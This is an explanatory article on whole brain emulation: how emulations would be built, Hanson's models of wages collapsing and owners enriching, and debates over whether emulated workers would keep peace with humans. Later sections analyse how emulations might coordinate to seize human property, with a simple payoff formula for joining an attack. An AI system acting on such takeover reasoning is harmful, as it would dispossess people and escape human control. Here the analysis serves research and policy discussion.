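# Whole brain emulation and peace between emulated workers and humans

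## What a brain emulation is and why peace with humans is in question

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, accurate enough to behave essentially as that brain would. The mind that results from running the model is also called an emulation, or an upload in older writing. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found meaningful progress only in small animals such as worms and fruit flies. People have nonetheless argued for more than thirty years about how emulations would affect the human economy and human safety. Unlike any worker so far, an emulation could be copied, with all its training, as quickly as a computer copies data.

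The economic side of the argument starts with *If Uploads Come First* (1994) by Robin Hanson, who had worked in artificial intelligence research and later became an economist. Hanson supposes that engineers learn to emulate brains before they learn to write human-level intelligence from scratch, so human skill still earns money when the first emulations arrive. Because emulations could do paid work, investors would fund more of them, and their number could rise as fast as factories made the hardware to run them. Biological humans would become a shrinking minority, many of them living off property, beside a huge population of workers who own little. Later writers disagree about whether those workers would let humans live and keep their property.

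### From a brain to a running model

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides emulating a brain into three steps: scan the brain, translate the scan into a model, and run the model. The roadmap came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford attended by neuroscientists and computing experts.

Most writers expect the first scans to be of dead brains. Technicians would fix the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. The workshop's consensus was that this requires a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Slicing destroys the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also describes gradual and non-destructive routes, but they remain speculative.

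Software then traces each neuron through the stack of images, works out its type and connections, and estimates the strength of each connection. A map of neurons and synapses, known as a connectome, lacks much of this information, so modellers also need recordings from living brains, or chemical labels in the tissue, to tell how each part responds to a signal. A computer then runs the model step by step and links it to a robotic or simulated body. Hanson thought a mind with no such link to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

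An emulation of a brain produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom define this formally. Let a brain have a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule $f$ under inputs $I$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and let its outputs be $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model with its own state $X$ and rule $F$ simulates the brain if, given a matching start and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$ once the states are relabeled one for one. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model will match the original thought for thought. In practice, an emulation only has to stay within the range of things the original might have done.

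Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A model that matches a person only in familiar situations also gives little idea of what that person would do in a very unfamiliar one, such as waking up as one of a million copies.

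How much of a brain counts as "whole" is partly a convention. Zanichelli and colleagues require at least 90 percent of the neurons, while their project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets the threshold at 95 percent. An emulation can meet either definition without being accurate, so researchers have to measure accuracy separately.

### Copying a mind without understanding it

Hanson argues that people could reproduce a mind even while neuroscience is still far from explaining one. He compares the task to porting, which means moving a program from one kind of computer to another, and he explained the comparison most plainly to the science journalist John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Suppose a firm depends on a program that runs only on an obsolete computer. Its engineers could watch what the program does, guess how it works and write a new one. Or they could write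 an emulator, which is software that makes a new machine behave like the old one, and run the original program on it unchanged. To write the emulator, they must understand the old machine thoroughly, but they do not need to understand the program.

A brain's cells are like a computer's hardware, and the memories, skills and character they store are like its software. Someone who knew how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones could move a mind to a computer without knowing how that mind thinks.

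Sandberg and Bostrom accept this but add that modellers need some theory to know which data matter and to check the result. They also say that it depends on an assumption called scale separation. An engineer can emulate a computer from its bits and ignore the currents in its circuits, because the fine behaviour of the currents doesn't affect the logic. A brain may also have a level below which detail can be ignored, perhaps the synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if it has no such level, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

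In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that the comparison between brains and computers is limited because evolution, unlike computer designers, had no reason to keep software separate from hardware. Some neurons, for instance, appear to fire to clear metabolic waste, and a silicon part with no metabolism could not match them perfectly. Only experiments are likely to settle whether it could match them well enough to do a lawyer's job.

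If porting works, engineers could copy a mind without understanding it, but they could do little to redesign it, so they could not simply program emulations to be harmless. They could choose whom to scan and which copies to keep, but the first emulations would still have ordinary human motives. Hanson told Horgan they would have "mostly the same range of desires as humans". This matters for peace because emulations could be generous or resentful, and could keep promises or break them.

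### What follows from being software

A computer could copy an emulation's state onto new hardware while the original kept running. The two minds would be identical for an instant, then diverge as they had different experiences. The copy would need no childhood or schooling and could start work at once. All the emulations copied directly or indirectly from one scanned person make up a copy family, which might have millions of members. Hanson thought some families might be very loyal and others might fight constantly.

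A stored copy also serves as a backup. If an accident destroys an emulation's hardware, someone can restart the emulation from its last save, and it loses only the time since then. Hanson expected this to change attitudes to death. Suppose a copy takes on a risky venture, runs out of money and faces eviction, meaning that someone will stop it because it can no longer pay for its hardware. Some emulations would find this terrible, while others would think it not much worse than drinking too much at a party and forgetting it. Hanson expected the second attitude to spread because emulations that held it would take more of the profitable risks.

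An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. Hanson considered an emulation that runs about 260 times faster than a human brain, so that it lives through a year in under a day and a half. A body able to keep up with it would be about 7 millimetres tall and use about 16 watts. Interest rates would seem tiny to such a mind, and the Earth would seem enormous because messages would take so long to cross it. Human institutions would also seem slow. If a court took a month to rule, a litigant running at that speed would experience a wait of more than twenty years.

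An emulation can also travel over a communication line like any other file, which exposes it to theft. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, discusses Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system can erase the mind on it, alter it, or copy it without leaving a trace. Hanson raised the same danger in 1994, imagining an emulation that loses a single copy to pirates and ends up with millions of copies working as slaves in hidden places.

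### Whether an emulation would be conscious

Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Chalmers defends that view by imagining a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond identically, so the person's behaviour never changes. If silicon could not support consciousness, it would have to vanish with the replacement of a single neuron or fade without the person noticing, and Chalmers finds both hard to believe. Seth replies that perfect silicon replacements cannot exist, but grants in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that such objections do not disprove functionalism. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect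 structure, gives another reason for doubt. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude from it that a detailed brain simulation on an ordinary computer would no more be conscious than a simulated star would bend the space around the machine. The theory allows for a conscious silicon brain if its hardware has a causal structure like the brain's, as *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states explicitly. When Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters for *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median respondent gave an 88 percent chance that brain simulations could in principle have experiences, but only a 15 percent chance that one would be the first computer system to have them. They warn that their sample probably leans towards people who find the idea plausible, so the 88 percent is weak evidence of wider opinion.

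The economic argument does not depend on whether emulations are conscious, because an employer pays for the work and not for any experience behind it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can fill a human job from one that has experiences, and note that filling the job requires no strong metaphysical assumption. Hanson argues that an emulation must act as if it feels, since the original would, and that many people will therefore believe it does. An emulation without consciousness could still default on a loan or join a revolt. Consciousness does matter for judging what humans do to emulations, and above all for deciding whether owning one is slavery.

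A related puzzle about identity affects who owns what after copying. Chalmers imagines that Dave's brain survives the scan, leaving both a BioDave and a DigiDave, and he finds it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions. In his 1994 example of copying, Hanson assumes a similar division, in which the original keeps the painting, the spouse and the job, and the copy starts from scratch.

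### Some terms from economics

Someone has a property right in a thing when other people, and usually a government, will uphold their claim to use it, keep others from using it, and sell it. A contract is an agreement that a court or some other authority will enforce. The most important contract in Hanson's paper is a loan in which an investor pays for a new copy's hardware and the copy repays the investor out of its wages.

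Hanson expected wages to fall towards subsistence as copies of emulations multiplied. A subsistence wage just covers food and shelter for a human, or running costs, mainly the rent of computer hardware, for an emulation. Once emulations undercut their pay, most biological humans would have to become rentiers, people who live on income from property rather than work. Their safety would then depend on their ownership of land, shares and loans. Expropriation means taking such property without consent or adequate payment, either by force or by a change of law, such as one cancelling all debts owed to humans.

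A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station, with no telephone, may both walk to the big clock because each guesses that the other will. Existing law can also be a focal point. If every emulation expects the rest to keep respecting humans' property titles, one that seizes a human's land acts alone against everyone else. But the titles are worth very little if each emulation expects the rest to join in seizing property.

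### Three ways peace could fail

Emulations might attack humans or seize their property. They would outnumber humans, many would think faster, and they would do most of the work, presumably including that of soldiers and police. In 1994, Hanson asked what would happen if emulations refused to repay their loans and grabbed other capital. He expects shared institutions to prevent this, because emulations who live, work and trade among humans under the same rules would have human friends and reason to worry that they might be the next targets. Others doubt it. Carl Shulman has described groups of related emulations, which he calls superorganisms, whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Fear for their own futures would do little to restrain such workers.

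Humans might enslave emulations. Whoever controls the hardware decides whether an emulation runs, how fast, and under what conditions. Chomanski compares this dependence to that of a very small child, except that the emulation would have an adult's mind and might never become independent. Chomanski proposes designing institutions to protect emulations, and in particular letting them leave one protector for another, since the officials who guard them would be as self-interested as anyone else. Slavery would also make an attack on humans more likely. Hanson pointed out that slaves and sharply segregated classes have rebelled in the past, and thought it might be especially unwise to treat emulations as property.

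The people and states that own emulations might fight each other even if emulations and humans had no quarrel. Hanson expected that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban would only delay emulation until some country went ahead. That country could copy its best soldiers and restore them from backup after they died. But in 1994 he saw no clear military consequence beyond the speed of the change. He thought cheap soldiers were one more case of cheap labour and did not determine whether attack would be easier than defence. He worried more about delay, because a late transition would probably be sudden, and sudden transitions carry a greater risk of military and social instability. His paper has almost nothing on what a single government or company might do with millions of fast, obedient copies before any rival had them.

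## How copying would lower wages and enrich owners, 1994 to 2008

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson begins his economic argument by imagining an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and has no preference about whether more minds like hers exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no job and no savings, so the lawyer agrees only if she thinks its life would be worth living. Hanson expresses that judgement as a minimum income, from wages and interest on any starting wealth, that would pay for the lowest standard of living she would accept for a copy.

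If lawyers earn well above the minimum a lawyer would accept for her copy, an investor can lend the price of the hardware, and the copy can start life in debt and still find the bargain a good one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and an emulation's computer and body cost $40,000. An investor lends the $40,000 at 10 percent, so interest is $4,000 a year. Power, cooling and space cost $2,000. The lawyer wants a copy to have another $6,000 for a pleasant virtual home and some time off, which makes her minimum $12,000. The first copy earns nearly $100,000 and can repay the loan in six months, so the lawyer and the investor have good reason to do it again.

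Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so pay falls. At around $30,000, biological lawyers can no longer live on it. At $12,000 the first lawyer stops agreeing to copies, but a second emulated lawyer, just as good, may want only $1,000 of comforts and accept pay as low as $7,000. Investors keep copying her until pay reaches that level. If clients spend the same total on contracts whatever the price, about 14 million emulations on $7,000, nearly all of them copies of the second lawyer, replace a million human lawyers on $100,000. Hanson claims that, in general, pay in a trade falls close to the lowest that any one capable emulation will accept. A few willing people are enough to cause this, as long as they cannot conspire to keep their pay up.

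Hanson later told Gizmodo that pay for a job must fall to the rent on the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus enough extra to get two capable emulations to compete. He thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers', because early emulations might lack good bodies. Copies of one person also tend to think alike, which is a handicap in creative work, though clients might value a contract lawyer whose millions of copies share one reputation. Where no emulation yet knows a trade, investors could also lend the money to learn it.

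### Which minds would multiply

Hanson concedes that most people who would make good workers today would refuse to live on such low pay, but he expects their refusal to matter less with every round of copying. Because people who refuse make no copies, the population fills with copies of people who value life even when it is hard. Each copy also takes on its original's outlook far more exactly than a child takes on a parent's. This kind of selection needs many generations among biological humans, which is too slow to keep up with a changing world, but a new generation of emulations can arrive as fast as a factory can build computers.

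Lenders would speed this up because they can choose whom to copy instead of waiting for unsuitable copies to fail. If pay for contract lawyers stood at $12,000, a copy of the first lawyer would have nothing to spare, and one bad year would put it in default or make its life, by its own standards, not worth living. A copy of the second lawyer would have $5,000 to spare, so a lender who wanted the money back would pick the second. Hanson feared that someone might go further and reshape values with drugs or even torture, restarting each trial from the same saved mind, but he suspected that people already vary enough to make this unnecessary.

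Hanson expected selection to favour emulations whose choices bring their line of copies the greatest return over the long run. Those reluctant to copy themselves would end up with a small share of the population and its wealth. Those that copied themselves for pleasure would multiply at first and then fall behind, because they would have spent money on copies that did not earn it back. The winners would still pay for skills, and for leisure if rest made them work better, but they would rarely pay to raise a child when they could copy a trained adult. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson suggested that if docile minds proved the most productive, the workforce might consist of trillions of copies of a few very docile people.

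Lenders who choose borrowers likely to repay are also choosing people who keep agreements, which matters for peace. Hanson suggested that lenders could strengthen this habit by refusing every copy in a family once one had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to the family as a whole, if the law allowed either arrangement. Both methods threaten a family's future credit, so they would do little to deter a family that expects to get rid of its creditors permanently. A good repayment record is therefore only weak evidence of how an emulation would behave in a revolt.

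### Why output would grow in step with capital

Machines have mostly raised human wages so far. Hanson explains this in IEEE Spectrum by picturing all tasks as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. When a task goes under water, some people lose their jobs, but the tasks still above water become more valuable. Cheap mass-produced cars, for example, ruined saddle makers but raised the pay of car designers. Emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks. Once they were cheap enough, the sea would reach a wide plateau, and a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs.

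In a simple model, output is $Y = K^a L^{1-a}$, where $K$ is the value of ordinary capital such as factories and tools, $L$ is the number of workers, and $a$ lies between 0 and 1. While the number of workers is fixed, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last. If $a$ is one half, doubling capital raises output by only 41 percent.

Now suppose that anyone can buy a worker in the form of hardware worth $c$, and ignore human workers for the moment. Total capital is $W = K + cL$, because the hardware that runs the workers is capital too. A dollar spent on tools earns $aY/K$ a year. A dollar spent on worker hardware earns the wage, $(1-a)Y/L$, divided by $c$. Investors move money towards whichever earns more until the two returns are equal, which happens when $K = aW$ and $cL = (1-a)W$. Putting these back into the first equation gives

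$$Y = B\,W, \qquad B = a^a\left(\frac{1-a}{c}\right)^{1-a}.$$

$B$ does not depend on the amount of capital, $W$, so output, $Y$, is proportional to capital. The return on capital, $r$, equals $B$, and the wage is $w = rc$, the yearly rent on one worker's hardware.

For example, let $a$ be one half, measure money in thousands of dollars, and let each worker's hardware cost 4. With total capital of 800, investors hold 400 in tools and 400 in hardware for 100 emulations. Output is 200, the return is 25 percent, and each emulation earns $1,000 a year. With 1,600 of capital, there are 200 emulations and output is 400, but the return and the wage do not change. If the hardware instead falls to a quarter of its original price, the return doubles to 50 percent and the wage halves to $500. Wages are half of all output in this example, but the emulations pay their entire wages to the owners of capital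 as rent or loan payments, so the owners receive all of the output.

In September 1998 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, told a mailing list that he had done a formal analysis, and that growth could rise tenfold while wages fell as fast as computer prices. In the full paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, output is $Y = A L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the general level of technology, $L$ counts humans and human-level machines together, $K$ is other capital, and $M$ is ordinary computers. He assumes that the exponents add up to less than one, so returns diminish even when every input grows. He chose this so that the model would settle into steady growth instead of accelerating without end. Output is therefore not strictly proportional to capital, but the result for wages is much the same. If a computer's price is $P$, the interest rate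 is $I$ and computer prices fall at a rate $d$, the computer must earn $(I+d)P$ a year to cover the interest and its own loss of value. Once investors are buying human-level machines, competition holds the wage at that figure, so wages fall as $P$ falls.

Write $g_A$ and $g_H$ for the growth rates of technology and of the human population. The economy's growth rate before and after the change is then

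$$g_{\text{before}} = \frac{g_A + \alpha g_H + \gamma d}{1-\beta-\gamma}, \qquad g_{\text{after}} = \frac{g_A + (\alpha+\gamma)d}{1-\alpha-\beta-\gamma}.$$

Human population growth does not appear in the second formula because people are no longer the scarce input, and the falling price of computers has a much larger effect on growth. Hanson sets $\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, with technology growing at 1 percent a year, population at 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years. Economic growth then rises from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, and the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The equations also imply that wages halve every two years while the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months.

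### From eighteen months to a few weeks

Hanson's better-known estimate, that the economy could double in weeks or months, rests on other arguments. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), he drops the assumption of diminishing returns. Industrial economies can build machines quickly but cannot quickly produce skilled people to use them, whereas factories could turn out emulations as fast as machines. He concludes that an economy might double in a month, a week or less, as long as land and raw materials remain plentiful. The simple model supports the form of this argument but not the speed. In that model, the growth rate is $B$ multiplied by the share of income that owners reinvest. To double every month, even with everything reinvested, factories, computers and workers would together have to produce their own value in about six weeks, and whether they could is an engineering question.

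Hanson also argues from history. He estimates in IEEE Spectrum that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Each change multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250. He infers that one more such change would bring a doubling time of a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives roughly three weeks to three months. Two past jumps are also very few to project from. The growth paper cited a similar projection, whose median forecast was a shift to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. The world economy has not made that shift.

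Allowing technology to improve with practice makes growth faster but also makes the model unstable. In that version, moving less than one percent of output from human to machine labour cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving one percent makes growth accelerate without end. Because such a small change alters the result so much, this version is a poor guide to how fast growth would be.

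Recent growth theory supports the structure of the argument but gives less reason to expect such rapid growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work given enough computing power. Once they do every task that growth depends on, output becomes a constant times the sum of computing power and human labour, with each person counted as the computing power needed to replace them. Adding human workers to the simple model gives the same form, $Y = B(W + cH)$, where $H$ is their number. Output then grows as fast as the stock of computing power, and faster if computers also do the science, but Restrepo finds no explosive growth unless computing power itself grows explosively. For the economy to double every month, computing power would have to grow at roughly that pace.

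Physical work could slow the change further. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds on the old observation that movement and perception are harder to automate than reasoning. In its example, labour's share of income drops to about one half as computers take over mental work. The share stays near that level for a long period, then reaches zero by year 100, when computers have taken over manual work too. On this account, Hanson's janitors would have several more decades before computers replaced them.

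### What humans would live on

Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, told his audience that humans could live comfortably off their investments, because a portfolio spread across an economy that doubles every week would double every week too. This depends heavily on owning assets beforehand. In a made-up example, Ana and Ben each earn $60,000, but Ana has no savings and Ben has $50,000 in a fund that owns a little of everything.

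This example uses the growth rates from Hanson's conservative model, in which wages halve every two years and wealth doubles every 18 months. If the fund returns 60 percent a year and Ben, like the average owner, spends a quarter of the return and reinvests the rest, he spends 15 percent of the fund each year and the fund still grows by about 45 percent.

| Years since emulations became as cheap as people | Wage of either | Ben's fund | What Ben draws from it | Ben's total income |
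|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $7,500 | $67,500 |
| 3 | $21,200 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $51,200 |
| 6 | $7,500 | $800,000 | $120,000 | $127,500 |
| 9 | $2,700 | $3,200,000 | $480,000 | $482,700 |

Ana is destitute within a few years unless somebody supports her. Ben has a lean period, with his income dipping below $49,000 in the third year, and then becomes rich. If he had started with $5,000 in the fund, he would have been very poor for several years before it grew large enough to live on. A faster transition would shorten the lean period but leave less time to prepare.

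Two things could protect Ana's wages. One is work that customers want only from a human. Hanson calculates that if such work keeps 5 percent of output, human wages eventually rise with the economy, which then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The other comes from Restrepo's model, in which total wages never fall below their level before the change. Restrepo reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so competition would force employers outside it to pay them at least what they could earn there. This holds if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In Hanson's model workers also need tools and buildings, and Ana and her neighbours would have to outbid emulations for them. Restrepo admits that the proof fails in that case, though he expects the damage to be limited because AI would also expand the supply of things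 like energy.

Even Ben's position weakens in one respect. Suppose biological humans begin with 95 percent of all wealth and go on spending a quarter of their returns, while emulations spend only a twentieth. With the same 60 percent return, human wealth grows at 45 percent a year and emulations' wealth at 57 percent. In general, if humans start with a share $h_0$ and reinvest a fraction $s_H$ of their returns while emulations reinvest $s_E$, the human share after $t$ years is

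$$h(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-h_0}{h_0}\,e^{(s_E - s_H)\,r\,t}}.$$

Humans' share of all wealth falls to half after about 25 years and to under 5 percent after 50, although each human is far richer than before. In an economy that doubled every month, their share would fall to half in about sixteen months. Such a gap in saving is likely because selection favours emulations that cut any spending that brings no return. Hanson accepted the result, and told readers who did not want many copies of themselves to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". These figures do not measure how safe a shrinking minority's property would be.

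### Who owns capital to begin with

Ana is more typical than Ben. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent hold no stocks. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that American households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains why this would matter more after automation. Labour income is spread fairly widely because every person has one brain, but a few people own most capital and even fewer own AI, so inequality rises by default when income moves from labour to capital.

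Trammell also doubts that the assets ordinary people hold would protect them. In 1994 Hanson advised buying mutual funds and real estate, but a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or computers, and much of its price reflects closeness to other people's jobs. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might at least hold solar panels. Privately held firms, which small investors can rarely buy into, have grown from 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent, so these investors can't really buy a fund like Ben's, which holds a share of everything.

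The gap would also stop correcting itself. At present, when the rich accumulate capital, each extra machine earns less because there are too few workers to use it, and wages rise. Trammell argues that full automation would end this effect. The people who save most and invest best for the long run would then keep getting richer relative to everyone else, whether they were emulations or the heirs of today's billionaires. This is consistent with Hanson's claim that owners would grow rich. His suggestion that nearly everyone could be an owner looks much weaker, because it depends on property being widely owned, which it is not.

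### Selling future wages and taxing copies

Hanson argued that the transition could make almost everyone better off because total wealth would rise even as the value of human labour fell. Most people would gain if they held similar mixes of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations, and if enough of the emulations' wages went to repay those loans. He proposed that people like Ana, whose only large asset is their future pay, sell part of it for shares in a fund.

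The timing of the sale is critical because the price depends on what buyers expect wages to do. Suppose Ana sells a tenth of her wages for the next thirty years, or $6,000 a year at her current pay. A buyer who wants a 10 percent return and expects her pay to hold steady would give her about $57,000, which would put her in Ben's position. A buyer who expects her pay to start halving every two years would give her about $13,000. Once the transition is common knowledge, the people who most need this insurance can no longer afford it. Hanson predicted that many people would fail to diversify and would later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

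If politicians had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax emulations and copying instead of banning them, and to pay the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. Emulations on subsistence wages have nothing to spare, so most of the burden would fall on the owners of their hardware. In the simple model, a 36 percent tax on emulations' wages cuts the return on capital from 25 percent to 20. The economy grows more slowly than it would without the tax, but faster than it would without emulations. Hanson noted that, counted per copy, the tax awkwardly takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

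He also conceded that his plan was politically weak. Governments would have to identify who had lost, and political systems have often failed to reach such bargains even when everyone could gain. Growth economists now also point to capital flight. Trammell imagines an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax, so that all new investment goes to the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country takes around a decade to hold twice as much capital as the other. At 100 percent, it takes a year at most. Robot factories also wouldn't need a skilled local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, and a tax haven might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell therefore thinks that a tax able to contain inequality would need strong international coordination, which he expects to become harder to arrange. Restrepo mentions another possibility: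 the public could own computing power, as some countries own their oil, and share the returns.

Even if a human government managed to tax emulations, Hanson thought especially heavy taxes might be unwise, because they could help turn emulations into a separate and resentful class with a reason to rebel.

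## The first argument that shared institutions would keep the peace, 1994 to 2009

Near the end of his 1994 paper, Hanson asks what would happen if emulations tried to take over by force. He answers with two comparisons. Today's children could grow up and refuse to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, the American state pension. Short people could revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. Few people worry about either, and Hanson thinks the reasons would also apply to emulations. His argument runs roughly like this:

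1. Most societies contain many groups that could take over by force if their members could coordinate.
2. They rarely do, partly because the attackers would have to fear being next. If short people kill the tall people tonight, somebody may kill the blond people next week, and plenty of short people are blond.
3. They also hold back because of ties across groups. Some of a short person's best friends are tall.
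4. Violence is more common where groups live apart. Hanson's examples are wars between neighbouring countries, revolts by ethnic minorities against rulers of another ethnicity, and uprisings by slaves and segregated classes.
5. The best way to keep the peace with emulations is therefore to integrate them into society as fully as possible.

Emulations would live and work among ordinary people, and would lend and sell to one another through the same institutions they use with humans. Hanson advises against banishing emulations to space or the seas to spare other people the shock, taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property, whether as software or as something like dogs. A footnote extends the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

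The fourth step makes the conclusion depend on what humans do. Hanson predicts that emulations will be about as peaceful as short people if they are about as mixed in with everyone else.

### When joining an attack would pay

Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009) explained the second and third steps more fully, using retirees as an example. Everyone else could agree to rob or kill them. Reaching the agreement would be hard, so the victims would need enough property to make it worthwhile. One success would also make the next attack easier to organise, and the attackers would have to wonder which of them would be targeted next. Well-integrated victims are even harder to attack because they hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, suggest another group instead, and resist if they have to.

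A small calculation helps in judging how strong this deterrent is. (Later writers built proper game-theoretic versions for AI systems.) Let humans hold a share $h$ of all wealth. If emulations seized it and divided it in proportion to what each already owned, each one's wealth would grow by a factor of $1/(1-h)$. Let $c$ be what an attacker loses through planning, fighting and broken ties, as a fraction of its original wealth, and let $p$ be the chance that it later loses everything in another round. On average, joining pays if

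$$\left(\frac{1}{1-h}-c\right)(1-p) > 1.$$

Suppose humans hold a fifth of all wealth and the attack costs 5 percent. An emulation then gains by joining unless it puts its own chance of being robbed later above about 17 percent. If the attack costs nothing, an emulation gains whenever that chance, $p$, is smaller than the human share of wealth, $h$. Fear of being next therefore restrains only emulations that think they are almost certain to be robbed when humans own 95 percent of wealth, while a risk above 5 percent is enough once the human share falls to 5 percent. On these assumptions, the fear protects humans least in the early years, when they are richest, so they would need their own police and armies during that period.

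The formula leaves out anything an attacker might win in later rounds. If looting only moved property around, an emulation's expected gains and losses would cancel out, and fear of later rounds would deter only the cautious. That fear deters more when attacks destroy property or kill the losers.

### Whether humans are like tall people

Height varies smoothly, so a mob of short people would first have to agree on who counts as tall, and many of them would have tall children. The difference between a biological human and an emulation is much sharper, because one has a living brain and the other runs on a computer, and a government could easily keep a list of each.

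Katja Grace, in *might law save us from uncaring ai*, explains why a sharp line between groups is dangerous. People who want to break the law together usually have to recruit in secret, and each approach risks exposure. If a society has one obvious division, each member of the stronger side can expect the others to join without secret talks. The line also offers a natural place to stop, because emulations could tell themselves that humans were a special case and that no later attack would be so easy to organise. In the example above, an emulation that puts $p$ at 30 percent expects to end up 16 percent poorer by joining, while one that puts it at 5 percent expects to end up 14 percent richer.

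Emulations would have sharp lines among themselves too, because every emulation belongs to a copy family. A member of a small family might reasonably think that small families would be the next target after humans. This supports Hanson's argument, but only if there are many families. In 1994 he thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost all jobs. Grace points out that if three agents have as much power as everyone else combined, they can organise a takeover far more easily than millions of people can. A few dozen families that each acted as a unit would be closer to her three agents than to the population of a modern country.

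The comparison with student loans has a different weakness. Young workers who pay for pensions have a selfish reason to keep the system going, because they expect to be old one day, and most of them love some of the people who draw on it. Emulations would lack that selfish reason, because they will never become biological humans. Emulations scanned from living people might still have human parents and spouses, at least at first, but a copy made decades later may know no humans.

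Grace also doubts that the safety of retirees is good evidence that law protects people, since most people wouldn't want to rob retirees even if they could get away with it. She suggests looking instead at people whom the majority dislikes, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression is that they do suffer, but much less than they would without law, though she says she has not studied the matter closely. Her worry that machines might lack compassion is more serious for a machine designed from scratch than for an emulation, which would begin with ordinary human feelings.

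### Ties across groups, and what happens when humans have nothing to sell

Some evidence suggests that ties reduce violence. Gubler and Selway (2012) used data from more than 100 countries and found that civil war was nearly twelve times less likely to begin where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity. In such a country, an ethnic group includes rich and poor people who live in different places and worship differently. Gubler and Selway argue that rebel leaders there have less control over their own group and find fewer recruits who identify with the cause.

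That finding supports Hanson's premise but makes his forecast look less plausible. In the economy he describes, most emulations are workers on very low pay and most humans live off property. Emulations would also probably cluster where hardware is cheap to run. Class and region would therefore reinforce the division between emulations and humans instead of cutting across it. The economist Bryan Caplan later objected that differences in speed would also separate them.

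Living side by side does not always prevent violence. The genocide in Rwanda began in April 1994, the month after the date on Hanson's paper, and some Hutus attacked their Tutsi neighbours. Omar McDoom of the London School of Economics estimates that one in five adult Hutu men committed violence (LSE 2014). The genocide happened even though, by his estimate, four-fifths did not. Hanson and Grace both write as though attackers need the support of most of the powerful side, but it may be enough that most people do not intervene.

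Integrating emulated workers and humans only halfway could be worse than keeping them apart. Rutherford, Harmon and colleagues (2011), in *Good Fences*, tried to predict ethnic violence from census maps alone. Their theory is that thoroughly mixed groups are peaceful because none is large enough to impose its customs on public places, and that well-separated groups are peaceful because each runs its own affairs. They expect violence between these extremes, where one group dominates a patch of territory but outsiders keep crossing into it. In the former Yugoslavia, the correlation between predicted and reported violence was as high as 0.89. In Switzerland, mountains, lakes and cantonal borders keep most groups apart. The highest predicted risk between language groups was beside the Jura mountains, which separate the groups only partly, and that area had arson and bombings before voters created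 a new canton there in 1978.

Rutherford and colleagues apply the theory only to violence between communities, and it might not fit emulations at all. But it gives some reason to doubt Hanson's warning against separation. Separation would still be a problem for human rentiers because, unlike Swiss cantons, which can largely support themselves, they would depend on wages and rents that emulations pay.

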